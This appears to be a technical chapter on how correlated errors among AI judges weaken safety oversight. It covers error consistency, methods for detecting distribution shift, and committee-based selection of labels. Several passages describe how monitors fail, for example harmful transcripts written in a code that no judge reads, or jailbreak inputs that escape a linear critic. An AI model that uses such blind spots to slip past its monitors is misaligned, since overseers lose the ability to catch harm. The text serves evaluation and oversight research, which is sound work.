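Two accurate judges often agree just because both are usually right. To find out whether they share errors, the evaluator has to remove the agreement that their accuracy explains. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing measure called error consistency. This measure uses the equation behind the three-judge formula to calculate how often two judges of a yes/no question would agree if their errors were independent.

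For two judges who are 90% accurate, this expected agreement is 82%. For two who are 50% accurate, it is 50%. Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Error consistency is 0 for judges whose errors are independent and 1 for judges who are wrong on exactly the same cases. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, Judge A is 98.5% accurate and Judge B is 97.6% accurate, so they would agree on 96.2% of the pool if their errors were independent. They agree on 97.5%, which gives an error consistency of 0.35. Krippendorff's alpha for the same verdicts is 0.53. Alpha corrects only for the agreement expected from how often the judges flag transcripts, so agreement on correct verdicts still raises it.

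Judge A is wrong on 150 transcripts and judge B on 240. If their errors were independent across the pool, about 4 would coincide, but the table has 70 shared errors. Some of the excess arises because harmful transcripts are harder for both judges. Calculating this separately for harmful and harmless transcripts raises the expected number to 19. The other 51 must come from something more specific that the judges have in common.

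For questions with several options, Goel and colleagues extended the measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They also used the probabilities models assign to each option, not just their final choices. An evaluator needs labels to calculate any of these measures, because they all depend on the judges' accuracies.

### Which models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues looked for features that predict shared errors. Besides the 71 models described earlier, they studied 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Sharing a developer raised that rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers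 controlled for developer and architecture. These features leave much of the agreement unexplained. For example, one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of this increase.

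Newer measurements also show that AI judges share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On a general benchmark, the three were 91% to 93% accurate. The correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

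Using models from different developers did little to reduce error correlation. On the general benchmark, the average correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. Among the small models, those from the same family had less correlated errors than unrelated models on one data set and more correlated errors on another.

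Wrong reference labels could inflate some of these figures. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the case right appears to make the same error. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But that test used the small models, which were wrong on more than a third of cases. For judges that are wrong on only 8% of cases, a few bad labels could account for a noticeable part of their shared errors.

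A common way to express the cost of correlation is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. These equivalents measure how much the panel's average error rate can vary by chance and don't predict how accurate its majority vote will be.

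Kohli's study provides more direct evidence. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts (9%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, almost none of these verdicts would have been wrong. However, the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, and many items were chosen because people disagreed about them, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

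The cause of shared errors is still unclear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper and faster kind of model built for judging. The LLMs also made nearly all the errors that one of these models made confidently. The paper lists several possible causes that its data can't distinguish, including similar training, overly literal reading, and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

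### What happens to shared errors in a comparison

Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share, though a comparison can sometimes remove it. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) studied this with opinion surveys rather than safety evaluations. Researchers sometimes have language models answer a survey in place of people, and they want to know which of the resulting estimates to trust before paying for human answers.

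The study used 60 questions from two international surveys, 12 countries and six models from four families. Each model answered every question many times as a randomly chosen person from a given country. A level was the share of a country's people who choose a particular option, and a difference was the gap in that share between two countries. Zerhoudi averaged the six models' estimates and compared the result with the real survey. An estimate was invalid if it was wrong by more than ten percentage points, valid if it was within ten points, and unresolved if sampling error made it impossible to tell which.

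The measure of disagreement was the spread of the six models' estimates. It predicted invalid differences with an AUROC of 0.87 and invalid levels with an AUROC of 0.71. The gap between the two AUROCs was about the same in both surveys.

To explain it, Zerhoudi divided the errors into three parts:

error = shared by all models and the same in every country + shared by all models but different between countries + specific to one model

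Suppose all six models overstate support for some policy by 15 points in both Germany and Japan. Because the models agree, checking for disagreement would not reveal this error. The estimated difference between the countries is still right, because the 15 points cancel. In the study, 58% of the variance in the errors was shared by all the models, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. Comparing countries therefore removed about 38% of the total error variance, none of which could be detected from disagreement between the models.

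Zerhoudi tested this explanation by estimating the constant error for each question from human answers in seven countries and subtracting it from the estimates for the other five. The average error in the levels fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting the correction for an unrelated question made the estimates worse, so the improvement depended on matching the correction to the question. The correction also left the models' disagreement unchanged, as expected if it removed an error that disagreement doesn't measure.

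Cancellation was far from complete because about a fifth of the original variance was shared by all the models but varied between countries. This variance stayed in the differences, and disagreement between the models could not reveal it. The average error was 16.6 points for differences and 19.9 for levels. Among the differences that could be resolved, 63.7% were invalid. When the 20% with the most disagreement were sent to human respondents, the invalid share of the rest was still 54.8%, and about half of the remaining differences were unresolved. Disagreement was useful for deciding what to check first, but low disagreement was not a reason to trust an estimate.

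A safety evaluator who uses the same judges on two AI systems could benefit from the same cancellation if the judges' shared errors affect both systems equally, but there is evidence that they often don't. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the answers of others, and found that this exaggerated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark free-text answers from two models, and it ranked them in the opposite order to their scores on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, while their multiple-choice scores were 41% and 51% respectively.

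### Finding shared errors

The most direct check is to have the expert label a random sample of the agreement set. This works well when shared errors are common. If 9% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's study, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one. It works less well for rare harms. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, 40 of the 9,600 that neither judge flags are harmful, and a random sample of 100 from those 9,600 would contain none of them about two times in three. The 150 transcripts that both judges flag should therefore be sampled separately. Thirty of them are harmless, so a sample of 20 would include four mistakes on average.

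Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 trusted labels to estimate both the judges' accuracy and their shared errors. But judges who are 92% accurate would each make only about eight errors on 100 cases, and any two would share perhaps five, which is too few for a precise estimate. An average correlation can also be misleading. In one of their simulations, they reversed labels on cases where a group of judges with the same bias had favoured the wrong response. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority verdicts got worse. Even a larger sample would not reveal mistakes that the judges share with the expert who labels it.

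Because harmful transcripts are rare, the evaluator can plant transcripts whose correct labels are already known and count how many every judge gets wrong. A and B miss the same fifth of the harmful transcripts, so 100 planted harmful transcripts of the same kind would reveal about 20 shared errors, whereas 100 random transcripts from the unflagged group would probably reveal none.

It is difficult to make test cases with known answers that are the same kind as the real ones. People can plant only the harms they have thought of, and obvious examples will make the judges look better than they are. Known answers can also miss rare faults. All the programs that Knight and Leveson, and later Ron and colleagues, studied had passed 200 tests, but shared faults remained. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million, the failure rate of the worst group of three in the later experiment, has a 92%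 chance of passing 200 random tests.

Adding a judge from a different family can turn some shared errors into visible disagreements. The measurements above suggest that a different developer is not enough and that a judge with a different level of capability adds more. But the small models in Hossain and colleagues' study were right only about 66% of the time. If such a judge made errors independently of one that is 92% accurate, the two would disagree on more than a third of cases, and most of those disagreements would be the weaker judge's mistakes. The expert would have to sort through them to find the few cases where the stronger judge was wrong.

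Even very different judges can make the same mistake because they read the same instructions. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, some failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. If a safety rubric is similarly ambiguous, judges from every family may misread it in the same way. Labelled or planted cases will reveal the mistake only if whoever wrote the labels read the rubric differently.

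## Detecting a change in the inputs and estimating its effect

An error rate measured on one pool of transcripts may not hold for the next. If users start writing in another language or attackers find a new trick, the judges will receive transcripts unlike those the evaluator checked them on. Researchers call this *distribution shift*. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels.

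In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same, as when more of the transcripts are in Portuguese. A new policy that reclassifies some harmless answers as harmful isn't a covariate shift, because it changes the correct labels. Comparing the judges' verdicts can't reveal such a change, since the transcripts and the verdicts may be the same as before.

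Many changes in the inputs do not make a model perform worse. A judge model that reads Portuguese as well as English stays as accurate when Portuguese transcripts arrive, so an alarm would waste the expert's time. Engineers often monitor how much the inputs have changed, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such measures correlate only weakly with loss of performance. Disagreement between models is a more promising signal because it depends on how the models handle the new inputs.

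### Watching the disagreement rate

The simplest monitor records how often two judges disagree on familiar transcripts and tests whether the rate is higher on new ones. Judges A and B disagreed on 2.5% of the original 10,000. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 500 new transcripts, or 6%. At the old rate the evaluator would expect 12.5 disagreements, with a standard deviation of:

√(500 × 0.025 × 0.975) = 3.5

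Thirty disagreements is five standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would produce that many less than once in 10,000 tries, so the evaluator can conclude that something has changed.

Small samples are much less informative. In 50 transcripts, a 6% rate means only 3 disagreements, and at the old rate 3 or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5%, the evaluator would have to see at least 4 disagreements before flagging a change. If the true rate had risen to 6%, a sample of 50 would contain 4 or more only 35% of the time.

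Even a clear rise in disagreement doesn't prove that the judges have become less accurate. On the original pool, the two error rates added up to 3.9%, including the errors that both judges made. If the judges made just as many mistakes on the new transcripts but never on the same ones, disagreement would rise to 3.9% even though neither judge had become less accurate. If disagreement exceeds 3.9%, the judges must be making more mistakes in total, but one judge could be making all the additional ones. For example, new slang might lead B to flag an extra 3.5% of transcripts, all of which are harmless and passed by A. Disagreement would rise to 6%, but an evaluator who relied on A and used B only as a check would still get results as accurate as before.

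The opposite case, in which errors rise but disagreement does not, is more dangerous. Suppose 5% of the new transcripts contain harmful material in a code that neither judge can read, and the rest are like the old ones. Both judges call the coded transcripts harmless. Their disagreement rate falls slightly, to 2.4%, while A's error rate rises from 1.5% to 6.4% and B's from 2.4% to 7.3%.

### Training classifiers to disagree

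*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) trains new classifiers to disagree with the deployed model and measures how often they do. Disagreeing is easier on inputs unlike the training data, because on familiar inputs the new classifiers can't easily give different answers without getting worse at the original task. If they disagree with the deployed model much more often on new data than on familiar data, its answers on the new data may be unreliable.

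Suppose the deployed model classifies transcripts as harmful or harmless, and the evaluator has its labelled training data and 50 new transcripts without labels. The test, called the Detectron, works as follows:

1. Train a rival of the same type on the original labelled data, with a small added reward for contradicting the deployed model on the 50 new transcripts. With two possible labels, this means teaching the rival the opposite of the model's verdicts. With more, the training pushes the rival towards all the other labels equally.
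2. Give each contradiction 1/51 of the weight of a familiar case, so that contradicting all 50 verdicts is worth less than getting one more familiar case right. Stop training if the rival's accuracy on held-out familiar data drops by more than 5%.
3. Remove the transcripts on which the rival contradicted the model and train another rival on the remainder, up to a total of five. The test statistic is the share of the 50 transcripts on which at least one rival contradicted the model.
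4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with sets of 50 familiar transcripts that the model didn't see in training. The rivals will contradict the model on some of these too, and the results show how much success to expect when nothing has changed.
5. Raise the alarm if the share for the new transcripts is higher than in 95 of the 100 familiar sets.

A variant uses the entropy of the averaged predictions of the model and its rivals.

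Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on three shifts that reduce accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs in the CIFAR-10 classes, Camelyon17 is a set of lymph-node tissue images from different hospitals, and UCI Heart Disease is a set of patient records from several health systems. The table shows how often each method detected the shift in 100 random samples, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The ordinary ensemble consists of models not trained to disagree, so it is similar to the simple monitor.

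| Data set | New cases | Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 23% | 37% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 40% | 54% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 10% | 97% | 97% |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 13% | 96% | 100% |
| UCI Heart Disease | 10 | 2% | 24% | 45% |
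| UCI Heart Disease | 20 | 0% | 57% | 88% |
| UCI Heart Disease | 50 | 32% | 82% | 100% |

Ordinary disagreement worked fairly well on the photographs but almost never detected the change of hospital, possibly because the models made many of the same mistakes on the new slides. With 50 slides, a test based on the same ensemble's entropy detected the shift 82% of the time, so the models' probabilities had changed more noticeably than their classifications.

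Because all three shifts were harmful, these results don't show whether the Detectron ignores harmless ones. The theorem proves that a large enough excess of disagreement means the inputs have changed, but not that accuracy has fallen. The result also depends on how long the rivals train, because with too much training they contradict the model on nearly all inputs, familiar or new, and the difference in disagreement disappears.

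*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested D3M, a successor to the Detectron, on harmless shifts as well. The Detectron needs the original training data and has to train new rival models for each batch of inputs. D3M avoids both by giving the deployed model a last layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each label. It draws many alternative sets of predictions from that range and records the highest rate of disagreement between any set and the model's usual answers. It does this repeatedly on familiar data to set a threshold, then once on the new data.

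One test used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 did almost as well on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, did worse as the share of patients of other ages grew. D3M and the other methods all detected this change.

On the three earlier data sets, D3M detected the change in 74% of the CIFAR-10.1 samples of 50 cases, 99% of the Camelyon17 samples and 69% of the heart-disease samples. The heart-disease figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs. The comparison with the Detectron favours D3M because D3M was allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, whereas the Detectron figures are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%.

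*Suitability Filter* (2025) combines several signals from a classifier to test for a loss of accuracy. On one collection of satellite images, it detected every loss of more than 3%. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a separate model to estimate the monitored model's errors, but objects that this and similar methods don't connect an alarm to any procedure for responding. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors risk by combining a few human labels with a larger number made by a model.

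### Predicting accuracy from a line

An alarm doesn't show how far accuracy has fallen. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate the fall for many shifts. Miller and colleagues had shown in 2021 that when models are plotted by their accuracy on familiar data and on new data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Drawing that line requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that when pairs of neural networks are plotted by how often they agree on the same two sets of data, the points tend to follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an evaluator can use it to estimate the line without labeling the new data.

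The line is straight on the probit scale, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The evaluator measures how often each pair of models agrees on familiar and on new data, then finds the slope *a* and intercept *b* that best fit:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + *b*

The same slope and intercept then give each model's accuracy:

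Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + *b*

For the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, agreement gives a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. Consider a model that is 95% accurate on familiar images. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, the prediction is:

0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205

This converts back to an accuracy of 88.6%. The line through the models' true accuracies, with a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, gives 87.9%. Using agreement in place of labels adds only 0.7 percentage points of error.

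The method also lets an evaluator see from unlabelled data when the prediction is doubtful. If the agreement points are scattered instead of lying close to a line, the accuracy points may be too. In the main study, both agreement and accuracy lay close to a line on six of the eight shifts. Neither did on the other two, Camelyon17 and a set of wildlife photographs called iWildCam.

The table shows the average error of the predictions in percentage points. The refined version also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new data. The last column shows the error when the agreement rate is taken as the accuracy, a rule that depends on calibration.

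| New data | Line | Refined version | Agreement rate as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 1.44 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 8.31 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 6.01 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

Baek and colleagues used at least 50 networks for each shift, but versions of a single network saved during training also worked. Their predictions were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the agreement line didn't match the accuracy line. The method relies on an observed pattern, and the study doesn't prove that a new shift will follow it.

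*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the method to large pretrained models, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and the image model CLIP. These models usually get only light additional training for a new task, so copies of one model may remain too similar and agree too often on new data. The line then predicts too small a fall in accuracy.

The remedy was to start each copy with a different random last layer, the part that turns the model's internal features into an answer. On questions about Reddit posts, the average prediction error was then 3.5% of the true score, compared with 9.6% when only the order of the training data varied and 13.9% when each copy was trained on a different subset. Combining models from different pretrained families also worked on language tasks. The method was unreliable for pretrained models without additional training,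 and the study didn't cover long written answers.

The method can also overestimate accuracy when all the models have learned the same shortcut. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several image collections. In some collections, an irrelevant feature usually went with the correct label. For example, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. They then tested the models on data with many more exceptions. Because the models relied on the same shortcut, they made similar mistakes and agreed more often than they were correct, so accuracy predictions based on their agreement were systematically too high. Without a shortcut, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly.

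Safety judges could learn a similar shortcut. If most harmful transcripts in their training data contained abusive language, the judges might all miss politely worded instructions for a crime. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the points followed a curve when there was a shortcut, so a poor fit to a straight line might be a warning sign.

### Limiting the error with a worst-case critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for an upper limit on the error rate instead of a best estimate. They start from the fact that a classifier's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the correct labels:

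error on new data = error on familiar data + (disagreement with correct labels on new data − the same on familiar data)

Without new labels, the evaluator can't calculate the part in brackets. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the correct labels with the answers of a *critic*, a rival classifier trained to agree with the deployed one on familiar data and contradict it on new data. The difference between the critic's two disagreement rates is the *disagreement discrepancy*. If it is at least as large as the true difference, then with high probability:

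error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + disagreement discrepancy + sampling allowance

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar cases and 20% of new ones. The discrepancy is 18 points, so the limit on the classifier's error rate on new cases is 23% before adding the sampling allowance. With 10,000 cases of each kind and 99% confidence, the allowance is 3.4 points, which raises the limit to 26.4%. With only 68 new cases, as in some of the paper's tests, the allowance alone is at least 18 points.

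The limit depends on the assumption that the correct labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's answers. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the critic's answers were chosen to make the classifier look bad and the correct labels were not. They restrict the critic to linear rules applied to the deployed network's internal features or output scores, because a critic free to give any answer could contradict every new verdict, making the limit useless. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the limit itself, so an evaluator can't confirm it without labels for the new data.

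They tested the method on 11 collections of images. With internal features, the limit held for every shift when the networks had ordinary training, but it was 28 points from the true error on average. With output scores, it held for 98.9% of shifts and was 15 points from the true error on average. A competing method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence was off by 6.7 points, but it overestimated accuracy on 70% of shifts.

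The assumption is weakest for networks trained to make familiar and new data look alike internally. The critic then has little to distinguish the two, so the limit falls even if the true error doesn't. For these networks, the version of the limit that uses output scores held for only 75% of shifts.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found one reason the original limit is often too high. Some new inputs resemble familiar ones, so the critic has to agree and disagree with the classifier on nearly identical cases. They reduced the pressure to disagree on those inputs. In their tests on networks with ordinary training, using output scores, the average gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the limit held for only 93.4% of shifts, down from 98.9%.

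In safety evaluation, some people do choose inputs to defeat the classifier. A *jailbreak*, for example, is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. If the deployed judge's internal features are the same for a coded harmful transcript and a harmless one, a linear critic using those features can't contradict the judge on one without contradicting it on the other. The limit could then stay low even if the judge missed every coded transcript.

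### Applying these methods to safety behaviour

Most tests of these methods have used images, patient records or ordinary language tasks. Mishra and Liu come closest to safety evaluation by using CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, but their test measures whether a classifier recognises toxic text, not whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* proposes its measure for monitoring deployed models, but its experiments don't test for a shift.

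The more sophisticated methods are also harder to apply to the LLM judges that evaluators commonly use. The Detectron requires training rivals of the judge, D3M requires a special last layer, and the critic requires the judge's internal features or output scores. A company that sells access to a model may offer none of these. Agreement-on-the-line requires only verdicts and labels for the familiar data. However, it was unreliable for models without task-specific training, and many judges get their task only from a prompt. The simple monitor works with any judge, but it almost never detected the change of hospital.

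To monitor the chatbot itself, the evaluator first has to sort its replies into categories such as refusal and compliance. Mishra and Liu leave a general definition of disagreement for language models to future work.

An evaluator using any method needs some labels from the new pool, even when the disagreement rate is steady. In the example of the unreadable code, a random sample of 60 new transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one coded transcript.

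## Choosing which examples to label

An evaluator who can get only a few hundred expert labels has to decide which transcripts the expert should read. Disagreement between models can guide the choice, but the best way to use it depends on whether the evaluator wants to improve a judge, rank several models, or find failures to fix.

### Improving a model

In *active learning*, a program chooses which training examples people should label. *Query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in a 1992 paper of that name, chooses examples on which models disagree. It keeps several models that fit all the labels so far and requests a label for an example that splits them evenly. Half of these models will be wrong whatever the label is, so each label rules out about half of the remaining possible models.

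Their simplest example is a number-guessing game. Suppose every transcript has a severity score between 0 and 1, and the expert calls it harmful if the score is above a cutoff that the evaluator doesn't know. The expert's verdict on a transcript that scores 0.5 shows which half of the scale contains the cutoff. Labeling a transcript at the midpoint of that half cuts the range in half again, and after ten such labels the range is 1/1,024 of the scale. Narrowing it that far with randomly chosen transcripts would take about 2,000 labels on average, because most of them soon fall outside the range where the cutoff could be, so the evaluator can already predict their labels.

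Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a version with a committee of two:

1. Draw an unlabelled transcript at random.
2. Pick two classification rules at random from all those that fit the labels so far, and apply both to the transcript.
3. If they agree, discard the transcript. If they disagree, get its label and eliminate every rule that contradicts it.
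4. Stop after a long enough run of transcripts without a disagreement. For an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a program that had used ten labels would need a run of about 900.

They proved that the error rate falls exponentially with the number of labels for some kinds of classifier, including perceptrons, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. In the cutoff example, the error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of labels if the examples are chosen at random.

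Drawing the transcripts at random helps prevent the program from using its whole labeling budget on one kind of transcript. Suppose English and Portuguese transcripts have separate cutoffs. A program that looked only for the most informative label could keep choosing English transcripts, halving the range for the English cutoff each time and learning nothing about Portuguese. Query by committee avoids this because once the English cutoff is nearly settled, most of the remaining disagreements are about Portuguese transcripts.

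Agreement is strong evidence in this setting because the two rules are drawn at random from all the rules that fit the labels. A long run of agreement means that the remaining rules rarely differ on the transcripts the program is likely to receive. Judges from different AI developers are not drawn this way, and they may agree because they share a mistake.

With larger committees, the program needs a measure of how divided the members are. Engelson and Dagan, in *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*, used vote entropy. For a committee of *k* models, of which *V*(*c*) choose label *c*:

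vote entropy = −(1/log *k*) × Σ (*V*(*c*)/*k*) × log(*V*(*c*)/*k*)

With five models and two possible verdicts, there are three ways to split:

| Votes | Vote entropy, divided by log 5 | Vote entropy, divided by log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

Engelson and Dagan's scale reaches 1 only if every member gives a different label, which is impossible for five models choosing between two verdicts. Dividing by log 2 instead gives an even split a score of 1. Either way, the program would select the 3–2 cases for labeling first.

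One test of committee selection used part-of-speech tagging, which means marking each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Without selection, a tagger needed 98,000 labelled ambiguous words to reach 92.6% accuracy. With committee selection, it needed 18,000 to 25,000. Requesting a label whenever two models disagreed worked about as well as the more elaborate selection rules.

### When the disagreement is noise

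Freund and colleagues' proof assumes that every case has one correct label and that the expert never makes a mistake. A single wrong label can cause an error that later labels don't correct. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.7, but the expert mistakenly labels a transcript that scores 0.5 as harmful. The program rules out every cutoff above 0.5 and from then on selects only transcripts with lower scores for labeling. It ends up with a cutoff near 0.5, and the resulting judge wrongly flags everything between 0.5 and 0.7.

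Cases with no clear answer also waste labels. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. Always predicting heads is the best strategy, and it will be wrong 45% of the time no matter how much data is collected. Committee members trained on only a few flips may disagree about whether to predict heads or tails, but after a thousand flips nearly every member will predict heads, and the committee will stop selecting the coin for labeling. A method based on a single model's uncertainty would keep selecting it, because the model's estimate would stay close to 50%.

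A committee still has the problem if the coin is fair. Every member's estimate gets closer to 50%, but chance determines whether it falls just above or just below. On average, two members will disagree roughly a third of the time, however many flips they have seen. A type of transcript that divides experts evenly would have the same effect and could keep being selected for labeling indefinitely.

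An evaluator can check whether disagreement comes from noise or a lack of data by giving some of the contested transcripts to two experts separately. If the experts disagree too, a clearer rubric will help more than additional labels. The evaluator can also retrain the committee with more labels of the same kind, which should reduce disagreement caused by a lack of data but not disagreement caused by noise.

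Noisy or unlearnable cases are a serious problem in practice. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested active learning on questions about images, using five models and four data sets. A wide range of methods failed to beat random selection and kept choosing questions that the models couldn't learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the image or knowing outside facts. When the researchers removed more of these questions from the pool, active learning needed fewer labels. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) also found poor results for every method it tried and investigated ambiguous, underspecified and mislabelled examples as a possible cause.

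Theory gives little reason to expect that choosing which examples to label will greatly reduce the number of labels needed in general. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have proved exponential reductions only in very special cases, and that other proofs rule them out as a general result. Its own algorithm achieves exponential reductions by declining to classify cases where either label is almost equally likely to be correct.

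Recent results for language models are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which a model produces pairs of answers, a judge marks the better answer in each pair, and the model learns from those judgments. It compared random pairs with pairs chosen using the model's own uncertainty. On harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, the chosen pairs gave little or no consistent advantage, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The main exception was a small model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed during harmlessness training with random pairs but remained stable with chosen ones. The study tested only one selection method, which didn't use a committee, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

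*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) found a clearer benefit from selection when a large model writes training examples for a small one. Random selection needed 33% to 100% more examples to match the best methods, but two methods designed to choose varied examples did little better than random. An evaluator who wants to improve a judge should therefore compare any more complicated method with random selection in a small trial before adopting it.

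### Ranking models

To rank two models, an evaluator needs cases on which one does better than the other. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, judges A and B would disagree on fewer than one transcript, on average, in a random sample of 30, so the sample would provide almost no evidence about which judge is better. If the expert instead labelled 30 random transcripts from the disagreement set, A would be right on about 20 of them and B on about 10.

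*Maximum discrepancy competition*, or MAD, goes further and selects the cases on which two models differ most. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, used it to rank eleven image classifiers. They collected 168,000 unlabelled photographs and ran every classifier on them. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they selected the 30 photographs with the most different predictions, which gave 1,650 to label. Predictions of "chihuahua" and "watermelon" counted as more different than predictions of two dog breeds. Both classifiers also had to be at least 80% confident, and a limit on repeated predictions kept the photographs varied.

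People then checked whether each photograph contained what each classifier had named. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the photographs. Both were right on 32.9%, usually because the photograph showed more than one object, and both were wrong on 13.6%. The number of labels needed depends on the number of classifiers but not on the size of the pool, so adding photographs to the pool takes only computing time.

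The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the classifiers' ranking on ImageNet, a standard labelled test. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order. One classifier fell from third to seventh. It is hard to know whether such differences are mistakes, because the photographs were new and the selected ones were unusually difficult. The study also didn't compare the selected photographs with 1,650 randomly chosen ones, so it doesn't show how many labels the selection saved.

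Feng, Ding and colleagues applied the method to eight chatbots in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024). They generated 30,000 prompts in each of four areas: science, mathematics, writing and coding. In each area, they selected ten prompts for every pair of chatbots, favouring prompts that produced the least similar answers in meaning and that differed from those already selected. Without the second criterion, four of the ten writing prompts in their example were about poetry. Volunteers then made 280 comparisons in each area, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie.

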